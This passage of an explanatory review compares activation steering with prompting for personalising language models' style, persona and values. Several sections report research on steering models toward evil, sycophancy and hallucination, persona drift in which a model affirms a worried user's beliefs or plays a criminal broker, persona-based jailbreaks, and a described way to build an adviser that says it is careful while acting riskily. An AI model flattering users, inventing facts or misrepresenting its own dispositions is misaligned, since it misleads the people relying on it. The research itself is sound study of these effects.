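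More elaborate steering has since beaten prompting on part of AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte's every-layer PSR scored 1.120 on one layer's concepts in the larger Gemma model, against 1.075 for the prompt. On the smaller model it scored 0.871 against 0.731, although its responses were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. Prompting's lead over ordinary steering vectors is well established, but it doesn't hold against every steering method.

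#### Fifty behaviours

Which method works better also depends on the behaviour. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with simple role prompts on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
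| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth type, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering handled double spacing well but often did worse than prompting on capital letters.

Bas and Novak argue that steering can adjust a disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as what Marie Curie discovered. Jumle's results also suggest this, since leanings survived to some extent and facts hardly at all. On this view, a vector might make Ruth's emails brisker but couldn't give the model the date her boiler broke.

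Steering may also have an advantage when a request conflicts with the model's usual behaviour. Zhu and Zhu found that prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting mathematical answers in a box, which models tend to do anyway. Steering gave stronger control when they wanted the answer without a box. Bas and Novak found that hallucination was more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting. Most personal preferences, such as leaving out exclamation marks, probably conflict less with what the model usually does.

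Steered responses were much less relevant and coherent than prompted ones, which the trait scores don't measure. They averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted responses averaged about 80 and 88. These averages cover all trials, so very strong steering settings may account for much of the difference. Bas and Novak also steered only layer 15, and another layer might have worked better for public figures or formatting.

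## Steering style toward one writer

An operator can ask for styles such as double spacing or capital letters by name, but a method that imitates Ruth's style has to work from her past texts because her style has no name.

### LaMP and LongLaMP

Most experiments on steering style toward one writer use LaMP or its successor, LongLaMP. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) has seven tasks. In three, the model predicts a label, and in the other four it writes a short text: a news headline, the title of a scholarly article, the subject line of an email or a paraphrase of a tweet. *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) added four tasks with longer outputs, in which the model completes an email or writes an abstract, a product review or a Reddit post. The real emails average 93 tokens and the real reviews 305.

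Both benchmarks score an output by the words it shares with the user's real text. One user in LaMP wrote the headline "Social Media Gone Awry: Tips for Teens to Stay Safe", and a steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". Each has ten words, and they share "tips", "for" and "safe", so ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, is 0.30. ROUGE-L counts only the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, allowing gaps, which here is "tips for" and gives 0.20. METEOR also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem, so "teen" would match "teens".

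A model can raise these scores by guessing what the user said as well as how she said it. A headline in exactly her style that shared no words with hers would score zero. Standard ROUGE software also discards punctuation, so an exclamation mark in one of Ruth's emails would not affect the score.

Salemi and colleagues' results show that little of a good score may depend on the user. They fine-tuned a small model to do each task with one past text in the prompt, and varied how they chose that text. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

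| Past text in the prompt | Headlines | Titles | Email subjects | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.378 | 0.358 | 0.455 |
| Random, from any user | 0.147 | 0.370 | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| Random, from the same user | 0.148 | 0.371 | 0.470 | 0.460 |
| The same user's most similar text | 0.159 | 0.393 | 0.558 | 0.471 |

A random text by the same user helped the model barely more than a random text by any user. A text on a similar subject helped much more, which suggests that the model mainly used the text's content and format. One random text may be too short to reveal a style, but a higher ROUGE score on LaMP is weak evidence that a model has learned a user's style.

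### StyleVector

Zhang and colleagues call their steering method StyleVector. It is a difference in means with a new source of contrastive pairs. For each input x in the user's history, a general model such as GPT-3.5 writes its own answer ŷ, called the neutral answer, to set against the user's real text y:

v = mean(h(x, y) − h(x, ŷ))

The activations come from the last token, and the operator adds αv at one layer to every token the model generates.

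Besides the costs given earlier, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely each method's output matched the users' real texts. The scores are ROUGE-L.

| Task | Untouched model | Retrieved texts | Adapter | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| Reddit posts | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| Headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
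| Scholarly titles | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |

StyleVector scored highest on every task, though only by a tiny margin on abstracts and headlines. A negative α lowered scores below the unsteered model's, so the direction is related to the users' real texts.

The retrieval baseline looks weak, however. Kumar and colleagues ran the same model, Llama-2-7B-chat, on the same three long-form tasks and found that retrieval raised ROUGE-L on all of them. Their METEOR scores with retrieval were also higher than StyleVector's (0.301 to 0.297 for abstracts, 0.200 to 0.195 for posts and 0.187 to 0.180 for reviews). On ROUGE-L, retrieval scored higher on abstracts and StyleVector on the other two. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the settings differed. For example, Kumar and colleagues retrieved up to four texts, while Zhang and colleagues always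 used two. Even so, the results cast doubt on StyleVector's advantage over a well-tuned prompt.

The large gain on scholarly titles may simply reflect shorter output. The unsteered model scored only 0.109 on ROUGE-L but 0.234 on METEOR, which gives more weight to including the right words than to leaving out wrong ones. This suggests that its titles were far too long. Real titles average nine tokens, so a vector that only shortened the output would raise ROUGE-L.

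### What the subtraction isolates

Because the neutral answer responds to the same input, subtracting it should remove the topic and leave the style. But the neutral answer also has an author, which is a language model. We can therefore split the difference into two parts:

Ruth − model = (Ruth − people in general) + (people in general − model)

Only the first bracket is specific to Ruth. The second would be the same for every user. Steering toward it would make the output less like a chatbot's, which could raise everyone's scores without personalising anything.

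Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each user to distinguish that user's real texts from the neutral ones using the model's activations. At every layer, it ranked a real text above a neutral one more than 85 per cent of the time. They take this as evidence that the model encodes each user's style, but a classifier that had learned only to recognise human writing would also do well.

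Other results suggest that the vectors do contain something more specific. The users' vectors form clusters, and users in one cluster tend to begin headlines with a number and end them with a note in brackets, such as "(PHOTOS)". Zhang and colleagues also had GPT rewrite one user's old headlines to end in exclamation marks, then recomputed the vector. The steered model then ended its headline with an exclamation mark. When they instead removed the colons from the old headlines, the colon disappeared from the new one. They tested only one user, but the results show that changing the style of the history can change the style of the output through the vector.

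Content can end up in the vector too. Suppose Ruth's email about the boiler mentions that she works from home, which GPT couldn't have known. The difference between the two emails then includes working from home. If she mentions it in only one of 50 emails, averaging nearly removes it, but if she mentions it in most of them, it stays in the vector and may turn up in an email about something else.

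### Three ways to remove the content

The later methods SteerX, GLASS and FleetPilot try to make the vector more personal. The table compares each with the alternatives in its own study. SteerX's scores are METEOR and the others are ROUGE-L, so scores are comparable only within a row. Where a study tested several adapters or numbers of examples, the table gives the best score.

| Study and task | No personal text | Past texts in prompt | Adapter | StyleVector | New method |
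|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerX, reviews | 0.191 | 0.209 | – | 0.210 | 0.214 |
| SteerX, Reddit posts | 0.165 | 0.191 | – | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| GLASS, headlines | 0.131 | 0.113 | 0.151 | 0.152 | 0.164 |
| GLASS, titles | 0.388 | 0.194 | 0.408 | 0.394 | 0.430 |
| GLASS, reviews | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.129 |
| GLASS, Reddit posts | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.095 |
| FleetPilot, headlines | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.167 |
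| FleetPilot, abstracts | 0.202 | 0.215 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.231 |

#### SteerX

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, look for the words in a user's history that depend on who wrote them. For each token, they measure how much the user's other texts help a model to predict it:

Δ = log p(token, given the user's other texts) − log p(token, without them)

Suppose "honestly" has a probability of 4 per cent in one of Ruth's reviews when the model is given her other reviews, and 1 per cent when it isn't. Then Δ = log 4 = 1.39, which is above the threshold of 1 that Zhao and colleagues set for reviews. They keep the tokens above this threshold, use a language model to turn them into a fluent description of the user, and mix that description's activations into the style vector.

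The test doesn't separate style from content, though. If Ruth often reviews films about dogs, her other reviews will also make "dog" more probable, so "dog" will pass the test along with "honestly".

SteerX's gains over StyleVector were small on the 8-billion-parameter model in the table. On a 14-billion-parameter model, SteerX's METEOR score for reviews was slightly lower than StyleVector's, and both methods scored below retrieval alone for Reddit posts. Every personalised method in this study had two retrieved texts in its prompt, and adding a style vector to these brought almost no further improvement. SteerX helped more when Zhao and colleagues combined it with Context Steering, which amplifies the effect of the user's history on the logits instead of changing activations.

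#### GLASS

In *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the leftover content "semantic residue" and try to reduce it with a sparse autoencoder. Their method, GLASS, uses two kinds of vector. For the global one, they average the autoencoder's features over every token the user has written and convert the result back into an activation. For the local ones, they group the user's past requests by vocabulary and compute a contrastive vector for each group, using other people's texts as negative examples. For a new request, GLASS applies the global vector at one layer and the nearest group's local vector at another.

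GLASS beat StyleVector on ROUGE-L in all four tasks. GPT-5, as judge, also rated GLASS higher, but the best average for any task was only 2.16 out of 5, on a scale where 1 means generic or unrelated to the user. The retrieval baseline is again suspicious, because adding past texts halved the score for titles, whereas Salemi and colleagues found that adding similar texts improved title scores.

The global vector mattered most. Removing it lowered the headline score from 0.164 to 0.138, not far above the score with no personalisation, while removing the local vectors lowered it by only 0.009. The global vector is a plain average with nothing subtracted, so it must include much of what all headlines have in common. The earlier problem also partly remains in the local vectors, because they contrast the user's real text with model-generated text.

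#### FleetPilot

*Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves that problem by running the model twice on the same past request and the user's real response, changing only the texts that come before them. In one run these are related texts by the same user, and in the other they are texts by other people. Both runs process the same human-written response, so the difference between human and machine writing cancels. The remaining difference comes from putting the user's own history before the request instead of other people's texts.

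That effect can still include topic, because a search matches the user's own texts to the request, while the strangers' texts are random. Du and colleagues acknowledge that topic, length and factual content may all contribute to the contrast.

FleetPilot stores two vectors for each past interaction, one for the residual stream after attention and one for the MLP's output. For a new request, it averages each vector across the most similar past interactions and adds the averages at the same two points. It also keeps past texts in the prompt. Adding vectors at both points, instead of one vector after the whole layer, raised the score for headlines from 0.158 to 0.167, but for abstracts only from 0.228 to 0.231.

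Du and colleagues emphasise that the method needs little data. With about six past abstracts per user, its ROUGE-1 was 0.392, against 0.383 for StyleVector and 0.376 for a private adapter. With about 59, it rose only to 0.397. GLASS is a more extreme case, scoring 0.158 on headlines with one past text and 0.164 with five. Needing little data helps new users, but we would also expect the same result if the vectors mostly conveyed what a good headline or abstract looks like, because a writer's habits should become clearer with more of her writing.

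### Whether one direction can hold a style

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector may mix several aspects of style, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and organisation. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, separated them. Their task is to rewrite one person's text in the style of another, given a sample of the other's writing, called the exemplar. For each aspect, they had a language model rewrite the exemplar four times, reversing only that aspect. The rewrites for tone, for example, keep the meaning but take the opposite tone. Subtracting the activations of the rewrites from those of the exemplar gives one direction per aspect.

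All the directions pointed partly the same way. Tran and colleagues call this common component the backbone. After they removed it from each direction, the residuals were on average 63 per cent as long as the full vectors, and 60 per cent of the pairs of residuals pointed partly against each other.

Suppose the direction for tone is (3, 2) and the one for structure is (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0.5), which keeps the 3 they share but reduces tone's second number from 2 to 0.5. Tran and colleagues instead weight each number by its share of the total size across aspects and by how well the directions agree. Weighting by size alone would give (3, 1), which retains more of the tone.

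They measured the results with StyleCAV, a model whose embeddings are meant to represent style and not topic. In development tests, steering with the backbone alone scored 0.267. Adding the residuals raised this to 0.339, and adding them in reverse lowered it to 0.153, so the residuals contain information about the target style. In a separate comparison with four aspects, plain averaging scored 0.442, below figurative language alone (0.463), while the weighted merger scored 0.485.

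It is less clear that the backbone represents authorship. Every direction is computed by subtracting a machine's rewrite from a person's original, so all of them would include the difference between human and machine writing. Tran and colleagues accept that the backbone may partly reflect the model that produced the rewrites. The names of the aspects are also approximate. According to GPT-4.1, rewrites meant to change vocabulary changed it more than any other aspect 98.5 per cent of the time, but rewrites meant to change structure changed structure most only 25.5 per cent of the time.

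The full method, A3S, also searches for a steering strength, α, for each text. It raises α in steps of 0.05 until the output starts repeating itself or fails to end, then lowers α and refines it. This achieved about the same style score as the best fixed strength while preserving more of the meaning.

### Copying and length

The next table gives results for rewriting Reddit posts with Qwen3-4B. LUAR is another embedding model, trained to recognise authors. Both style scores are calculated as (1 + cosine similarity) ÷ 2, using the similarity between the output and the exemplar, so 0.5 means no similarity. "Meaning kept" is the similarity in meaning to the source text, "overlap" is ROUGE-L against the exemplar, and "length" is the output's length divided by the source's.

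| Method | LUAR | StyleCAV | Meaning kept | Overlap | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.770 | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.3 |
| Aspect prompt | 0.653 | 0.478 | 0.662 | 0.113 | 17.3 |
| StyleVector | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.770 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
| TinyStyler (a small trained model) | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.4 |
| A3S | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.3 |

The simple prompt, which shows the model the exemplar and asks it to imitate the style, gets the highest LUAR score by a wide margin, largely because the model copies the exemplar. An exact copy would match the exemplar's style best, so a style score doesn't distinguish imitation from plagiarism. With Llama-3.2-3B, overlap with the exemplar was even higher, at 0.591, and the meaning score fell to 0.293. Tran and colleagues therefore exclude the simple prompt from their ranking.

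Length can also distort the scores, because a longer text gives an embedding model more style to detect. TinyStyler's outputs were more than four times as long as their sources, which may have helped its StyleCAV score. TinyStyler was also trained on embeddings from the same family as StyleCAV.

Human judges compared A3S with TinyStyler on 70 short Reddit texts, preferring A3S in 114 judgements and TinyStyler in 71, with 25 ties. This is good evidence that A3S is better than TinyStyler, but the judges didn't assess StyleVector or any prompting method. On the automatic scores, A3S clearly improved on StyleVector with Llama, raising StyleCAV from 0.552 to 0.676. With Qwen the improvement was only 0.023, so StyleVector's single direction did nearly as well.

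### Describing a style or extracting it

Tran and colleagues argue that activations preserve more of a writer's style than a description in words does. Their fairest test of this compares A3S with the aspect prompt, which asks the model to analyse the exemplar by aspect, condense the analysis into a list of descriptors and rewrite the source to match. A3S had the higher StyleCAV score on all three datasets. Letting the model reason at length before answering didn't make the prompt competitive, and in a separate test it lowered the prompt's score from 0.516 to 0.389.

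Part of the gap on Reddit probably arises because the prompted outputs were 17 times too long, which is more a failure to follow the task than to describe a style. On the longer LongLaMP texts, where prompted outputs were only about 1.5 times as long as the source, the gap in StyleCAV shrank from 0.200 to 0.114, and the prompt preserved more of the meaning (0.916 versus 0.863). The models in this study also had only 3 and 4 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues found that prompting's lead over steering on AxBench was much larger in a bigger model, so a verbal description of style might also work better in a bigger model.

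The other methods combine the two approaches. SteerX turns a user's history into a description, then extracts a vector partly from that description. It usually does slightly better than StyleVector, so the description must preserve at least some of the writer's style. FleetPilot keeps the user's texts in the prompt and also adds vectors.

The best approach for Ruth may depend on the habit. The instruction "Don't use exclamation marks" describes one of her habits completely, while a vector could only make exclamation marks less likely. Her sentence rhythm is harder to put into words, so a vector or a few of her emails should capture it better than a description. Extracted vectors have beaten short descriptions on small models, but they have not been shown to beat well-chosen examples. The simple prompt failed because the model copied the example it was given, and a larger model might follow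 an instruction not to.

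## Steering persona and character traits

A method that imitates Ruth's style needs her past texts, but a steering vector for a character trait can start from a single sentence, such as "calm: stays level-headed when the user is upset". Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduces an automated way to turn such a description into a vector. Like a persona description in a prompt, the vector personalises the model only if someone chose it to suit Ruth, and otherwise just customises it.

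### From a description to a persona vector

The method is a difference in means, with language models doing most of the preparation:

1. A person names a trait and describes it in plain language.
2. A language model writes system prompts, which are instructions that come before the conversation. Some encourage the trait and others discourage it.
3. The model that will be steered answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait.
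4. Software subtracts the average activation for answers that don't show the trait from the average for those that do. The result is the persona vector.

The scores matter because models don't always follow the prompts. If a model is prompted to act evil but refuses, its answer shouldn't count as an example of evil.

Anthropic's researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, mainly with three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Adding the vectors made the models discuss unethical acts, flatter the user and invent facts. The researchers could also use the vectors to predict behaviour before a reply began. When a system prompt moved the activations along the "evil" vector, the model tended to give an evil reply.

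In Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison across these three traits and both models, adding a difference-in-means vector at one layer changed the traits much less than a prompt did at the same level of coherence.

Steering with persona vectors can also reduce general accuracy. The researchers trained models on data that gave them bad traits, then subtracted the vectors during inference. This reduced the traits but lowered MMLU scores. Adding the vectors during training instead prevented most of the harm with little or no loss on MMLU, but that method changes the weights, so it can't be used on a frozen model.

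### The assistant axis

A model has a default character before anyone steers it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared it with 275 others, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer 240 questions under each of five system prompts per role. A judge model removed the answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations of the rest to get a vector for each role.

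They then looked for the direction along which the role vectors varied most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was close to the consultant's end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the assistant axis as

v = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the role vectors

Steering away from the assistant persona made the models more likely to adopt other personas. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that a laboratory in China had developed it. With steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made two of the models write mystical, poetic prose.

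### How the default character drifts

Lu and colleagues tested models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. The tested models stayed close to the default assistant persona when the user wanted help with code or writing. They moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. In one conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen told a user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality."

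Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just said, so drift seems to be less cumulative than the word suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Ordinary questions can therefore bring the assistant back to its usual range. After Qwen had played a criminal information broker for several turns, a few requests for practical explanations returned it to that range, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

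Angels and demons were about equally far from the default assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers, so distance from the default is not harmful in itself. Requests to write in a particular authorial voice also moved models away from the assistant, so Ruth might cause some drift just by asking for a letter that sounds like her. Prompted personas can have the opposite problem and fade back toward the default. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened within a few turns, as the model's attention to the system prompt declined.

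### Holding the character in place

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis, τ, and correct any activation that falls below it. They call this activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. Suppose τ is 5. If an activation's position, h · v, is 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v and the position rises to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering would add the same amount in both cases.

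Lu and colleagues capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the models with prompts that use a persona to elicit harmful answers. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, or by "roughly 50%" according to Anthropic's summary. It had little effect on scores in tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These results may slightly overstate how well capping works, because the researchers used the same tests to choose the layers and the threshold.

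Capping stabilises the character the developer chose, which may not be the one a user wants. It doesn't prevent all role play, since the capped Qwen still played the information broker while refusing or redirecting the harmful requests. But the tests didn't include harmless personas that users might choose, so a cap might make a playful assistant duller.

### Whether Big Five traits move separately

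Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) computed a vector for each trait from 5,000 texts that showed a high level of it and 5,000 that showed a low level.

The paper's main contribution is a hybrid method for choosing which layers to steer. Before use, the method applies weak steering to neutral prompts to find the layer where each trait's vector changes the output most. For each new prompt, it also finds the layer where steering changes the logits most. It then steers at both layers, with a weight of 0.8 on the fixed layer and 0.2 on the prompt-specific layer.

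The table shows how strongly Llama-3-8B's answers to questionnaire items expressed each trait, as rated by a judge model from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Extraversion | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Agreeableness | 1.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Neuroticism | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The average gap between steering up and down was 2.64 points. An earlier study of prompting reported 2.6, though with a different scoring method, so these results don't show that steering is stronger than prompting. Steering only the fixed layer gave a gap of 1.47, and steering only the layer chosen for each prompt gave 0.98. The hybrid clearly did better than either, but it steered two layers instead of one. A comparison with two fixed layers would show how much choosing a layer for each prompt contributes.

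Steering cost Llama at most 2.2 points on MMLU, but Ministral-8B lost up to 5.4.

The five vectors overlap considerably. The cosine similarity between extraversion and openness was 0.68, so moving an activation one unit toward extraversion also moves it 0.68 units toward openness. The neuroticism vector pointed partly against the other four. When Bhandari and colleagues forced the vectors to be perpendicular, steering became much weaker. They suggest that the traits share some meaning that the model needs to write coherently.

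Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found nearly perpendicular directions using a different method. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, and used linear regression to find directions in the activations that predicted the characters' scores. The two studies may disagree because a difference in means captures everything that tends to accompany a trait, whereas regression finds the direction that best predicts the score.

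Steering one trait can still change another even when their vectors are perpendicular, because later layers process the added vector. To check for this, researchers would have to steer one trait and measure all five. Neither study reports such a test, and *Persona vectors* also leaves open whether traits with similar vectors appear together. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026), a study of training methods, argues that testing one trait at a time risks overstating success, because a Big Five personality is a profile of all five traits.

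Frising and Balcells also found that their vectors had a narrow effect. Steering toward extraversion changed which statements the model selected to describe itself, such as "I am the life of the party". It had little visible effect on open-ended answers, and it stopped working when the prompt described an extraverted character.

### A model that only says it is agreeable

A persona has to show across many situations. If a model given an "agreeable" persona agrees with every questionnaire item about kindness and cooperation but otherwise behaves exactly as before, only its description of itself has changed, and it hasn't acquired the persona.

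In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models two personality questionnaires and a set of behavioural tasks, without assigning the models a persona. Only about 24 per cent of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent went in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

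They then added personas using three styles of prompt. One persona was agreeable, and its task measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. The other persona had strong self-regulation, or self-control in pursuit of goals. Its task was a card game in which the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with gains for good cards and losses for bad ones.

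For each persona, Han and colleagues tested how well the questionnaire scores or the behaviour predicted whether the prompt contained it. In the table, a coefficient of zero means that the measure does not help predict this. A coefficient of 3.95 means that a one-standard-deviation rise in the score multiplies the odds that the persona was present by about 52.

| Persona in the prompt | Matching questionnaire trait | Behaviour |
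|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

The questionnaire answers made the personas easy to identify but revealed almost nothing about behaviour. The personas also affected traits that the prompts didn't target. For example, prompting for self-regulation lowered agreeableness and openness, and it raised conscientiousness more than it raised self-regulation.

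This is strong evidence that a questionnaire can't confirm that a persona prompt has worked, but weaker evidence that such prompts are superficial. A persona prompt and a questionnaire about the same trait use similar words, so the questionnaire is an easy test. Sycophancy is a demanding test of agreeableness, because a kind adviser can keep her own opinion on a moral dilemma, and Ruth might want an adviser like that. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found similar mismatches across 25 models but notes that some are reasonable. A model whose questionnaire answers indicate that it usually favours the other person's perspective should still advise against that perspective when it is harmful. Bas and Novak's comparison also showed that persona prompts clearly affect open-ended writing.

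The choice of questionnaire also matters, because broad traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in the specific task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour with an average correlation of 0.40 on three tasks, while Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. But in the same conversation a model can read its earlier answers and act to match them, and the correlation for sycophancy collapsed when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. Persona prompts made the models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but did not do the same for their behaviour.

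The gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour remains even when the questions are designed for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used such a questionnaire and found that the models' answers barely matched people's ratings of their behaviour.

### The same test on vectors

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, ran a similar test on steering vectors. They made risk-taking vectors in nine ways and added them to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered two questionnaires and played two games, the card game and one about how far to pump up a balloon without bursting it. They used the same vectors at the same strength for the questionnaires and the games, so any difference in results couldn't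 come from the steering.

The researchers compared each effect with those of random vectors. The table shows median effects, measured in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. The researchers counted only effects above 3.5 standard deviations as clear.

| What the vector came from | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Broad Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
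| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Instructions to take risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 or 33.4, depending on the questionnaire |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |

Steering vectors made from descriptions of a person, including one made with the persona vector method, had a clear effect on how the model described itself in 31 of 40 tests, but no clear effect on its behaviour in any of them. Stronger steering didn't change this. The gap between self-description and behaviour that Han and colleagues found with prompts therefore also occurs with vectors, at least for risk-taking.

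Vectors made from instructions seem to affect both, but partly because they contain simpler cues, such as a tendency to choose larger numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed these cues, only 32 per cent of the effect on behaviour remained. Vectors made from the model's own choices had by far the largest effect on behaviour, but only 7 per cent of it carried over to the other game. These vectors seem to represent how to play one game boldly rather than a general willingness to take risks.

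These results show that an operator can't assume a vector made from a description of caution will make a model act cautiously. They concern one trait, fairly small models and simple games, and the researchers measured the probabilities of short answers instead of free text. They don't contradict the evidence that persona vectors can make a model flatter people or invent facts.

Kocielnik and colleagues found that the vectors that affected behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that affected self-description, so they could add one of each to make a model both describe itself as a risk-taker and act like one. When they reversed the sign of one vector, the model's description and behaviour pointed in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases. Someone could use this to build an adviser that tells Ruth it is careful while taking more risks.

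## Steering values and preferences

An adviser that sounds careful is no use to Ruth if it recommends risky funds, and its recommendations depend on its values. Researchers who steer values often use Shalom Schwartz's theory because it defines each value, comes with a tested questionnaire and predicts which values will conflict.

### Schwartz's circle

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. The original theory arranges ten of them in a circle. The table follows the circle's order, so its last group is next to its first on the circle. The tenth value, hedonism, falls between openness to change and self-enhancement.

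| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge) | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (personal success), power (status, and control over people and resources) | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (not upsetting others or breaking norms), tradition (respect for customs) | Openness to change |
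| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to you), universalism (the welfare of everyone and of nature) | Self-enhancement |

Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle have similar motives, so one choice can often serve both. Opposite values conflict, and Schwartz (2022) argues that people everywhere experience the conflicts between opposite groups of values. The values blend into one another, which makes any division partly arbitrary. Schwartz and colleagues therefore divided the circle more finely, into 19 values, splitting security, for example, into personal and societal security. Answers from 6,059 people in ten countries largely supported the predicted order of the values.

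On this theory, steering toward a value should have side effects even if the vector is perfect. Advice that puts Ruth's security first will usually recommend against the exciting option, so it expresses less stimulation. If a model's activations were laid out like the circle, we could calculate the size of these side effects. With 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, the cosine similarity is 0.95 between neighbours, 0 between values a quarter circle apart and −1 between opposites. Moving an activation 2 units toward security would then move it 1.9 units toward each neighbouring value and 2 units away from the opposite one.

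### Whether steering vectors reproduce the circle

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether real vectors have this layout. They used a version of the theory with 20 values and sampled 200 contrastive pairs for each value, with one answer expressing the value and one neutral answer. They then used rank correlation to compare the similarities between the vectors with those the circle predicts. Rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

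| Source of the directions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Three methods that optimise the vector for its effect on the output | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

Difference in means and autoencoder features both reproduce part of the circle, even after all the questions and answers were paraphrased, so the wording of the texts probably doesn't explain the match. But the match is much weaker in the instruction-tuned model, which is the kind people ask for advice.

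The optimised vectors changed their target value about as well as the others did, but their effects on the remaining values were less predictable. With the other methods, steering toward one value tended to raise its neighbours and lower its opposites. These changes are relative to the average effect, which Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted before testing for the pattern, so a vector that raised all 20 values could still fit it.

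They also subtracted the average of all the value vectors before comparing them, which removes what the vectors have in common. This shared part can be very large. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) made vectors for 21 workplace values, such as innovation and confidentiality, by contrasting responses that upheld all of a scenario's relevant values with responses that violated them. The average cosine similarity between values ranged from 0.91 to 0.94 across three models, so adding the confidentiality vector would mostly have added a general tendency to comply.

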